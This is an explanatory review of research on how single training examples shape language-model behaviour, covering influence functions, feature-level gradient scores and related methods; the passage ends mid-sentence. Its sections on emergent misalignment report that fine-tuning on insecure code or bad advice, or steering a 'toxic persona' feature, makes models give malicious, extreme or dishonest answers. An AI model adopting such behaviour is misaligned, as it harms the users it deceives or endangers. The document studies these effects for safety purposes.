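# Predicting and controlling how single training examples shape a model's generalisation

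## What one training example teaches a model

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text (pre-training). They then train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as questions with good answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and tasks with a score. This second phase, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model applies what it learned to inputs that were not in the training data, which researchers call generalisation. Generalisation makes training worth the money, but it is hard to predict because any one example contains many things a model could learn besides what its writer intended. A growing body of research uses the model's internal workings to predict which of those things an example will teach, and to let developers choose among them.

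Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a neural network), describes what it calls a toy example in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on many texts that do basic arithmetic in pirate speech gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Both effects are easy to see, and most people would want only the first. When Goodfire took apart the update from one such text, it found that the text also strengthened encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which presumably nobody wanted to teach.

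### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training changes, written θ below. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the plainest form of post-training, a developer supplies a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that response:

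L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum usually runs over the response only. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for instance, mask the prompt and count only the assistant's tokens. The computer then finds the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

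Here η is the learning rate, a small number (10⁻⁵ in that study). Practical optimisers rescale the gradient before the step, but the idea is the same.

These formulas weight every token equally. If the response is "Arr, that be 13, matey", the terms for "Arr", "be" and "matey" count as much in the loss as the term for "13". The pirate words will often get a bigger push, because the gradient at the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If a competent model gave "13" a probability of 0.9 and "matey" a probability of 0.01, the pushes have sizes 0.1 and 0.99. The example therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model gave a low probability, and for a capable model those may well be the tokens that carry the style rather than the answer.

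The effect reaches other situations because the same weights serve all inputs. Let B be some other behaviour, say the probability of a pirate greeting in reply to a question about tax law. One small step changes it by roughly

ΔB ≈ −η ∇B(θ) · ∇L(θ)

The change is large when the example changes the weights that matter for behaviour B. Pirate talk about tax presumably relies on many of the same weights as pirate talk about sums, so training on sums changes it too. By the same formula, one example has some effect on nearly every behaviour the model has. Most of these effects are tiny, but it is hard to know which ones are not.

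Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Goodfire concedes that DPO would solve the pirate problem if each sum came with a plain solution marked as chosen and a pirate solution marked as rejected. The model would learn from the difference between the two, because the effects of what they share largely cancel. But someone has to notice the pirate talk first and then write the extra data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini this way with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A developer cannot read such data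 in advance, because the model produces it during training.

### Looking inside

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads from a running vector of numbers called the residual stream and adds to it. Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists this among the field's core hypotheses. A direction that tracks a nameable concept, such as pirate speech, is called a feature.

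Researchers find features in two main ways. The first is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o has 2.1 million features. One activates most strongly on quotes from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". The second way, which takes less compute, is to pick a concept first and then compute a concept direction. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's average activations on safe answers to medical questions from its average activations on unsafe answers to the same questions.

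A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. Early probes tested whether a layer contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model writes. When Wang and colleagues steered ordinary GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction, it gave malicious answers. When they steered misbehaving models the opposite way, the models misbehaved less.

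### Why reading the data is not enough

One might hope to catch unwanted lessons by reading the training data carefully. Two groups of findings suggest that this fails.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with insecure answers. They then tested the model on 44 unrelated prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted answers as misaligned if they showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When the researchers mixed secure code into the training data, mild misalignment still appeared with 75% insecure answers. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. *Do Emergent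 Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of 1,344 samples after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and 34.5% after fine-tuning on bad financial advice.

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles the pirate case. Pre-training teaches the model many characters, including villains. Training on insecure code strengthens a villain because doing so lowers the loss, and the model then acts like that villain in other contexts too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models, where steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of such features and retrieved stories about villains and domination. The training context also seems to matter. According to *The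 Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), how far a behaviour spreads depends on the relationship between the persona evoked by the training context and the model's default persona.

The effect is less regular than the early reports might suggest. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but discriminatory answers rose by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. A developer who had asked only the usual eight questions would have judged the insecure code safe to train on. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unmodified. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

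The second finding, which Betley and colleagues named weird generalisation, concerns data that looks harmless, unlike the visibly bad data in emergent misalignment. They trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automatic search for datasets of this kind, each with about 150 prompts and responses. They searched with one small model and then trained five others on the datasets they found. Of the datasets that induce a 19th-century persona, 85% did so in all five models, so the effect depends largely on the data rather than the particular model.

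Ye and colleagues also tested whether experts could predict the side effects. Twenty-one machine learning researchers, who knew that there was an effect to find, read datasets from the collection and picked, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would induce. When any behaviour that the dataset induced counted as correct, the researchers were right 63% of the time and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 86%, against 50% for guessing. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The search had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to spot, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

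Tone can affect what a model learns outside toy examples too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, all factually defensible. They then asked it open questions such as "What do you think about" some social group. The fine-tuned model gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, compared with none before training. When they rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary assistant's tone but kept the content, the model's answers on other topics shifted less.

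### Forecasting and control

Forecasting means predicting, before a model is trained on an example, how much the example will strengthen or weaken each behaviour B on a given list, written ΔB in the notation above. Control means modifying the training step so that the changes we have decided we want stay about as large as they would have been, while the others fall close to zero. For the pirate text, a good forecast is that the model will get better at arithmetic and talk more like a pirate, and good control keeps the improvement in arithmetic with little of the pirate talk.

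A forecast can correctly predict the direction of a change but badly misjudge its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict unintended behaviour before fine-tuning. On one task, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed the behaviour in 63.4% of cases after fine-tuning, while the method had predicted 23.2%. Checking the data by keyword and by meaning, however, had predicted nothing.

In ordinary training, a developer must either accept everything an example teaches or leave the example out. Goodfire's essay proposes an alternative called "intentional design", which breaks each update into parts with readable labels so that someone can choose which to keep. A user who complains that the model talks like a pirate might make that choice, or a second language model might check every update against a written constitution. Developers might even reverse an unwanted part, so that training on pirate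 texts removes pirate speech. Goodfire warns that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model learns to express the concept another way.

The essay borrows a distinction from control theory. An open-loop system follows its plan without checking results along the way, like a heater on a timer, whereas a closed-loop system measures results and corrects itself as it runs, like a heater with a thermostat. Developers today mostly train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, so they get feedback only after each run, and sometimes later. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills in the training of Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out to increase dishonesty after deployment. Developers applied the lesson in post-training the next model, Opus 4.8. Closed-loop training would measure what the model is learning and adjust the training while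 it runs.

It is an open question whether this works better than careful data curation. Goodfire argues that curation is expensive and unreliable because curators have to guess at unwanted correlations and hope they haven't missed any. The findings on expert readers support the claim that it is unreliable. But someone still has to recognise an unwanted lesson in a list of feature labels, and Goodfire has an interest in the answer because it sells interpretability. The essay also says that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

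### One example, a cluster, a dataset

Claims in this field come at three levels of granularity, which are easy to confuse. Goodfire's breakdown of the pirate text is about a single example.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies clusters of training examples. Developers assemble post-training data from chunks, each with its own purpose, and a chunk can carry an accidental pattern even if no single example in it is at fault. If the prompts in a coding chunk are unusually formal, the model may learn that formal language calls for code. Murray and colleagues think patterns like this explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

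Mukherjee and colleagues make a claim about whole datasets. They trained five models on, for instance, unsafe medical advice, and compared the rate of unsafe answers to medical questions (p_in) with the rate on another subject such as home repairs (p_out). Across models and training settings the two rates fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches out rates near 0 and 1. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones. This regularity is useful, but applying it requires measuring a model that has already had the training, and it cannot identify which examples caused the effect.

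Success with larger groups of training examples does not carry over to smaller groups or single examples. A single example among thousands usually changes behaviour less than random variation between training runs does. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets no longer produced their side effect when they trained on them again. Measurements inside the model may be more sensitive. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the score on the 44 prompts was still zero.

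## Measuring the effect of one example by retraining and by influence estimates

The most direct way to find out what one example teaches is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and keep everything else the same. If B is a behaviour that we can score, the effect of example z is

ΔB(z) = B(θ_with z) − B(θ_without z)

Every forecast of an example's effect is an estimate of this number. Researchers usually take B to be the model's loss on one test item, which they call the query. For the pirate text, the query might be a question about tax law with an answer in pirate speech. If the loss on that answer is lower in the model trained with the pirate text than in the model trained without it, the text has made the model more likely to answer a tax question in pirate speech.

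This procedure, leave-one-out retraining, needs a separate training run for every example measured. It is also noisy, because random initial weights and data shuffling make even two runs on the same data produce different models. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving σ takes four times as many. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models still gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate.

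Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise in small image classifiers. They trained each model ten times with a given image and ten times without it, kept five late checkpoints from each run, and tested whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero. With 150 handwritten digits as training data, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied and 0.331 when the starting weights varied. With 500 colour photographs the averages were 0.487 and 0.692, so for most pairs of images any effect could not be distinguished from noise. A few pairs had clearly detectable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like those. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports a similar problem. When the starting weights, data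 order or batch size changed, the new leave-one-out scores correlated with the old ones at below 0.15.

### Paired pre-training runs

One way to reduce the noise is to start both runs from the same weights, train them on the same data in the same order and use deterministic arithmetic, so that they stay identical until the one example that differs. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) did this for pre-training, with 32 copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) trained from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

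Each run had 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of text per step. In three conditions, they replaced one row at step 200, when the learning rate peaked, with a row containing a 194-token passage. The first condition's passage described Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. The second's described Gizmo Harrington, a session pianist they had made up, and the third's consisted of random characters. In the fourth condition, the "twin", they left the original row in place. They ran all four conditions with eight random seeds and checked that, within each seed, the weights were bit-for-bit identical just before the swap.

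The models learned the passages from a single exposure. Fifty steps later, models that had seen the Harrington passage had a lower loss on it than models that had seen the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and this difference means about 4% more probability on a typical token. The advantage for the Nicol passage was 0.044 nats per token. Both effects appeared in all eight seeds.

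By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. For the Harrington passage, this is decent evidence of forgetting, since they would probably have detected any remaining effect above 0.025 nats. For the Nicol passage, the threshold was 0.079 nats, so the original effect could have survived in full undetected. They added these measurements after seeing their main results, which concerned the geometry of the weights.

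How far an example moves a model's weights is a poor measure of what it taught. By the end of training, the distance between the weights of a model that had seen a passage and those of its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Most of that distance developed while the model was forgetting the passage, and random characters moved the weights about as far as the Beatles stories did. Yet the model and its twin still behaved much alike. Along the straight line between their weights, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did between models with different seeds.

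The study covers one small model, one early training step and one pair of readable passages. The model trained on more than 9,000 further batches after the passages, so their effect could fade. Far fewer batches would follow an example near the end of a short fine-tuning run, so more of its effect might remain. Each run took 9.8 hours, for a total of about 315 hours. Retraining takes a lot of compute even as an occasional check on methods that need less. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence scores to study grammar, retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

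### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out difference from a single trained model. It does this by calculating how the best-fitting parameters would change if an example were given slightly more or less weight, rather than removed.

Let L(θ) be the sum of the losses ℓᵢ(θ) over all training examples, and suppose training has reached a minimum θ*, where ∇L(θ*) = 0. Now give example z a little extra weight ε. The new minimum θ_ε satisfies

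∇L(θ_ε) + ε∇ℓ_z(θ_ε) = 0

Write Δ for the shift θ_ε − θ*. To first order, ∇L(θ_ε) ≈ HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the second term we can replace θ_ε by θ*, because the error is of order ε². So

HΔ + ε∇ℓ_z(θ*) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_z(θ*)

A small shift Δ changes the query's loss q by about ∇q · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the query:

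I(z, q) = −∇q(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ*)

A negative value means that extra weight on the example lowers the query's loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1, so the predicted change on removal is −I. Some authors define influence with the opposite sign. The formula resembles the one for a single training step, with the inverse Hessian in place of the learning rate. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so one example can move them only a little.

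Suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. The training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a target y is ½(θ − y)². The total loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 3, and H = 3. A query with target 5 has loss 2 and gradient 3 − 5 = −2. The training example with target 6 has gradient 3 − 6 = −3. Its influence on the query's loss is −(−2)(1/3)(−3) = −2, so we predict that removing it will raise that loss by 2. If we remove it and retrain, the mean falls to 1.5 and the query's loss rises to 6.125, an increase of 4.125.

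The prediction is off by a factor of two because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 100 copies of each target, H is 300 and the predicted increase from removing a single 6 is 0.0200, compared with a true increase of 0.0201.

Koh and Liang brought this method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 55,000 handwritten digits. The predicted changes closely matched those from retraining.

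### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation needs a minimum with an invertible Hessian, and large networks usually have neither. Developers stop training before it converges, and in many directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. The usual fix, damping, adds a constant γ to the diagonal of the Hessian. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to approximate.

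The Hessian is also very large. For a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues made influence functions work on large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. They found that much of the influence came from surface features of the text, although abstract similarities mattered more in larger models. TrackStar, a 2025 method, compresses the gradients instead and has been used to score all the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. The compressed gradients take up to 87 terabytes to store.

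The formula also leaves out when the model saw the example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises the formula for treating the weights and the Hessian as constant throughout training. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the same passage had a clear effect at step 250 and no detectable effect at the end of training. A single score for the finished model cannot represent both results.

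It is unclear what influence estimates should be compared with. Researchers often continue training from the finished weights without the example, which takes less compute than starting again. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the two procedures agreed closely on moderately sized networks. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that influence estimates describe local changes around the trained model, whereas retraining without an example changes the model more globally. Influence estimates may therefore measure only how the current model would respond to a small change, which is arguably more useful to someone about to take one more training step.

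### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering many settings of the weights rather than one. They give each setting a probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)), so that settings with low training loss are the most likely. Extra weight ε on example z multiplies this by exp(−εℓ_z(θ)), which shifts probability towards settings that fit z well. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the Bayesian influence function:

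BIF(z, q) = −Cov(ℓ_z(θ), q(θ))

If the weights that fit the example well also tend to fit the query well, the covariance is positive, and more training on the example should lower the query's loss. In the one-parameter case with three examples, θ has a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3, and the BIF is −2.06, compared with −2 from the classical formula. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula leaves out.

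For a real network, Kreer and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the sampled weights close to the trained ones. They then take training steps with added random noise and record the loss on every example and query after each step. To first order, the result equals the damped influence function, but computing it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

The BIF scales better than EK-FAC with model size but worse with dataset size. EK-FAC starts with a large computation, which grows with the cube of a layer's width, but the result can be reused to score many examples and queries. The BIF skips this step, but every sample of the weights requires a fresh pass over every example. With 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 weight samples, the BIF ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models that Kreer and colleagues compared. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about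 five times faster. The BIF can also score individual tokens with little computation. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

The BIF's accuracy on language models is less impressive. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter model 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of Wikipedia texts, and compared the resulting losses with those each method predicted. The rank correlation was 0.11 for the BIF, after a wide search for good settings, against 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a method that multiplies gradients and ignores the Hessian. All three had standard deviations above 0.1. The BIF matched EK-FAC on image classifiers, but scores varied a lot between seeds. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions may not capture the true effect of individual examples. They did not check accuracy on the large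 models where the BIF is fastest, because retraining those would have taken too much compute.

### Choosing training data with LESS

For choosing training data, a rough ranking may be good enough. *LESS* (2024) introduced a method for picking, from a large pool of instructions and responses, the examples most likely to improve performance on a chosen task. The user supplies a few examples of the task as queries. The method first trains a model briefly with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the model, and saves checkpoints θₜ along the way. At each checkpoint it computes the gradient of each query's loss and the step that the optimiser, Adam, would take on each candidate example. Random projection compresses both into shorter vectors. The score of candidate z for query q is then

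score(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇q(θₜ), Γ(z, θₜ))

where ηₜ is the average learning rate around checkpoint t, Γ is the Adam step (with the sign of a gradient), and cos is the cosine of the angle between the compressed vectors. A high score means that training on z would move the weights in a direction that also lowers the query's loss. The user keeps the highest-scoring candidates and trains the final model on them.

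LESS uses no Hessian and does not assume that training has converged. In effect, it applies the formula for a single training step at several points in a run. It also stores the compressed candidate vectors so that the user can search them again for another task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats LESS's scores as one of several similarity measures, separate from the choice of how to select examples from their scores. But neither the cosine nor the ranking predicts how much a behaviour will change, so LESS cannot by itself supply the ΔB that a forecast needs.

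### A score without a concept

An influence score is a single number for an example and a query. If a pirate sum scores highly for a pirate answer about tax, the reason might be the pirate vocabulary, the numbers, or the length of the sentences. The gradient of the query's loss depends on all of these, and the score adds up their effects.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested what high-scoring examples have in common with the query. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one small language model on the full data and another on the same data without the sentences containing that property. They kept the queries that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores could identify the removed sentences. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target construction when it was a phrase like "there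 are few", but only 30% did when it was a reflexive such as "himself". For reflexives, a keyword search reached 100%.

Many of the other sentences were more loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored highly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length. The researchers found these patterns by reading sentences and sorting them into categories, since the scores alone don't show why a sentence ranked highly.

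We can narrow the query. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence's influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, then subtracted the second score from the first, so the effects of whatever the two sentences shared largely cancelled. This was essential for reflexives. Another option is to compute influence on a measure of the concept instead of on the loss. For the pirate text, we could subtract the score for a plain answer about tax from the score for the same answer in pirate speech. But, as with DPO, this works only for traits that someone already suspects.

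## Splitting an example's gradient into named features

Goodfire's method breaks down an update by starting from the training text, with no query, and scoring every feature in an SAE's dictionary at once. Because the features have labels, a person can read the resulting list.

### The score

The method runs the model on the text, forwards to get the loss L and backwards to get its gradient. At each token t, the residual stream holds a vector hₜ. The backward pass gives gₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to hₜ. In the SAE's sum for hₜ, feature j appears as a fixed direction dⱼ multiplied by an activation aⱼₜ, which is zero for most features at most tokens. Goodfire takes the inner product of dⱼ and gₜ, multiplies it by the activation, and averages over the T tokens:

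sⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ aⱼₜ (dⱼ · gₜ)

Strengthening feature j by a small fraction ε wherever it is active would move each hₜ by εaⱼₜdⱼ and change the loss by about εTsⱼ. If the score is negative, strengthening the feature lowers the loss on this text. Training steps against the gradient, so it should promote features with negative scores and suppress features with positive ones. Goodfire doesn't state a sign convention, and using the descent direction instead of the gradient reverses the signs.

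Here is an invented text of three tokens, with two features:

| Token | Pirate activation | Pirate inner product | Arithmetic activation | Arithmetic inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.1 |

The pirate feature's score is (0 − 0.8 − 0.6)/3 ≈ −0.47 and the arithmetic feature's is (−0.3 + 0 − 0.2)/3 ≈ −0.17. Both are negative, so slightly strengthening either feature would lower the loss on this text. Making the pirate feature 1% stronger would lower the total loss by about 0.014 nats, compared with 0.005 for the arithmetic feature. The scores only describe how the current model's loss on this text responds to the two features, so they don't show that the model will learn pirate speech 2.8 times as well as arithmetic, or that it will use pirate speech when someone asks about tax.

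Goodfire's figure for the real pirate text bolds the pirate-style features, which Goodfire identified from automatically generated labels. Other features on the list are useful, and Goodfire calls some, like the "So" phrases and the encouraging language, idiosyncratic to the example. If other texts in the dataset rarely open a sentence with "So", their gradients will probably not push that feature consistently, and its effect may disappear during training. Pirate speech is in every text, so its effect should accumulate. The average score over many examples is therefore probably more useful for a forecast than the score on one. The same formula works for a preference pair if we use the gradient of the DPO loss.

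### From a score to a behaviour

The score is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate only for small changes. This limitation may not matter much for a single training step. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that gradients strongly predict how the loss changes under activation perturbations of moderate size. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) warns that gradients can give inaccurate estimates of how much one part of a network influences another. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient through it tends to underestimate the effect of removing something upstream.

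A more serious problem is that training changes weights, and activations change only as a result. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive a similar score from the influence function, which makes clear what one has to assume. Let g be the loss gradient with respect to one layer's activations on the training example, and J_train the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights below that layer is then J_trainᵀg. A plain training step changes the same layer's activations on a different input, whose derivatives are J_test, by about −ηMg, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ. Along a concept direction v, the change is

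Δ(v · a_test) ≈ −η vᵀMg

Kowal and colleagues drop the Hessian and replace M with the identity matrix, which leaves v · g. This is Goodfire's inner product without the weighting by activation. Replacing M this way means assuming that the step moves the activations on every input by the same amount, directly opposite to the training example's gradient.

This assumption can even give the score the wrong sign. Suppose a layer has two-dimensional activations, with v = (1, 0) and g = (−0.2, −0.4). The simplified score is −0.2, which predicts that training will strengthen the concept. But if M has ones on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, vᵀMg is −0.2 + 0.32 = 0.12, so the same step weakens it. M also covers only the weights below the layer. Training changes the layers above it too, and these could learn to produce pirate words from a feature that has not become stronger.

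Neither score accounts for the optimiser, whose rescaling can give the actual step a rather different direction. The other examples in the batch also contribute to the step, and some may push the feature the opposite way.

One clear advantage of weighting by activation is that the score does not depend on how the SAE divides a feature's size between its direction and its activation. But a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores exactly zero, however much the loss would fall if it were active. This could be a serious gap for emergent misalignment, because the score will miss a feature like the toxic persona if it is inactive on the training text.

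Some problems come from the dictionary. Any part of hₜ that the SAE fails to reconstruct gets no score. Large dictionaries have many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a single push can give high scores to several features with similar meanings. According to *Features that Make a Difference*, SAEs may also learn a feature because the concept is common in their training text, even if it plays little part in the model's decisions. Goodfire calls its method "somewhat hacky" and adds that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, which would make the labels out of date.

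Goodfire does not report testing these scores against retraining. Kowal and colleagues retrained models to test four related methods, but not v · g. Their most relevant experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and misaligned opinions. They grouped the training examples by the SAE features active on them and added up each group's influence on a direction for "evil", using full influence calculations with an approximate Hessian. For an answer about revenge, the most influential groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence functions, which used the answer itself as the query, ranked topics such as tax relief and culinary experiences highly. Kowal and colleagues then removed the top groups and retrained the model. It was less evil when they chose the groups by influence on the direction than when they used ordinary influence functions.

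This is some evidence that named features can identify what in a dataset causes a behaviour. But the test was about clusters of examples rather than single ones, and the influence calculation takes far more computation than Goodfire's score. The SAE also came from a Gemma model, so its features show how that model represents the texts, not which features changed inside Qwen.

### Finding patterns in the gradients themselves

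Researchers have also looked for structure in weight gradients without an SAE. An early attempt, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023), trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text. For the model it describes, which had 12.2 million parameters, the researchers recorded how much each training example changed each weight outside the embedding layers. These records took up about 882 GB. The researchers had first recorded the changes from whole batches of 20 examples, but found no relationship between those changes and the text.

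The researchers then kept the largest weight changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. One neuron's weights changed sharply when examples contained "war". To check the link, they switched the neuron off and looked at all the cases where the model predicted "war" before or after. The prediction changed in 56% of these cases, typically to "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing the word. The size of the weight changes had linked the neuron to "war" but had not shown whether it promoted or suppressed the word. The neuron did not stand out when the researchers looked only at which neurons were most active on "war".

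The method linked 23 neurons, 1.92% of those in the model's feed-forward layers, to particular words. None were in the early layers. The researchers could not interpret any of the changes in attention heads. They also note that a feature spread across many neurons might change each weight only slightly, so a search for unusually large changes would miss it.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, deals with spread-out features by learning a dictionary of directions from the gradients. The experiment used Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and responses. Rosser computed a gradient for each example and used EK-FAC to compress it from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800, rescaling it so that directions of steep curvature would not dominate. He then approximated each gradient ĝᵢ as a sum of a few of 500 shared directions, or atoms:

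ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

This is similar to what an SAE does with activations, but here each direction describes a change in the weights. The clearest atoms corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, and rarely to topics. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms. But for most atoms, the examples had little in common. Rosser measured an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 examples, and only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1. He describes most atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

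To test whether the atoms affect behaviour, Rosser added scaled versions of five of them to the model's weights. On 100 test questions, moving the weights in one direction along the bulleted-list atom raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, and moving them in the other direction lowered it to 0%. This atom's coherence was 0.103, so an atom with a low score can still affect behaviour. These tests show that moving the weights along an atom changes behaviour, but not that the atom's examples caused the behaviour, which would require removing those examples and retraining. A typical atom also draws on about 100 examples, so the evidence is again about clusters rather than single examples.

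*The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) learns a feature's direction from contrasting gradients. This makes the feature's meaning clearer from the start, but someone has to choose the contrast, so the method is less suited to finding lessons nobody expected.

Researchers can also describe a gradient's shape without naming its features. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's gradient matrix into independent directions, each with a size called a singular value. The nuclear norm is the sum of these sizes, and the effective rank measures how evenly that sum is spread across the directions. A gradient with singular values 3, 0 and 0 has the same nuclear norm as one with 1, 1 and 1, but an effective rank of 1 rather than 3.

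Li and colleagues found that gradients from higher-quality data usually had a lower nuclear norm and a higher effective rank, and that gradients from reasoning data had a much higher effective rank than those from ordinary instruction data. These patterns were similar across model sizes within a family but differed between families. The measures might help to filter data by quality, but they cannot predict which behaviour will change, because gradients from pirate speech and plain speech could have the same singular values.

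### Components of the weights

Since training changes the weights, it would be natural to describe an update in terms of interpretable parts of the weights. Parameter decomposition tries to find such parts. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components, each built from two vectors:

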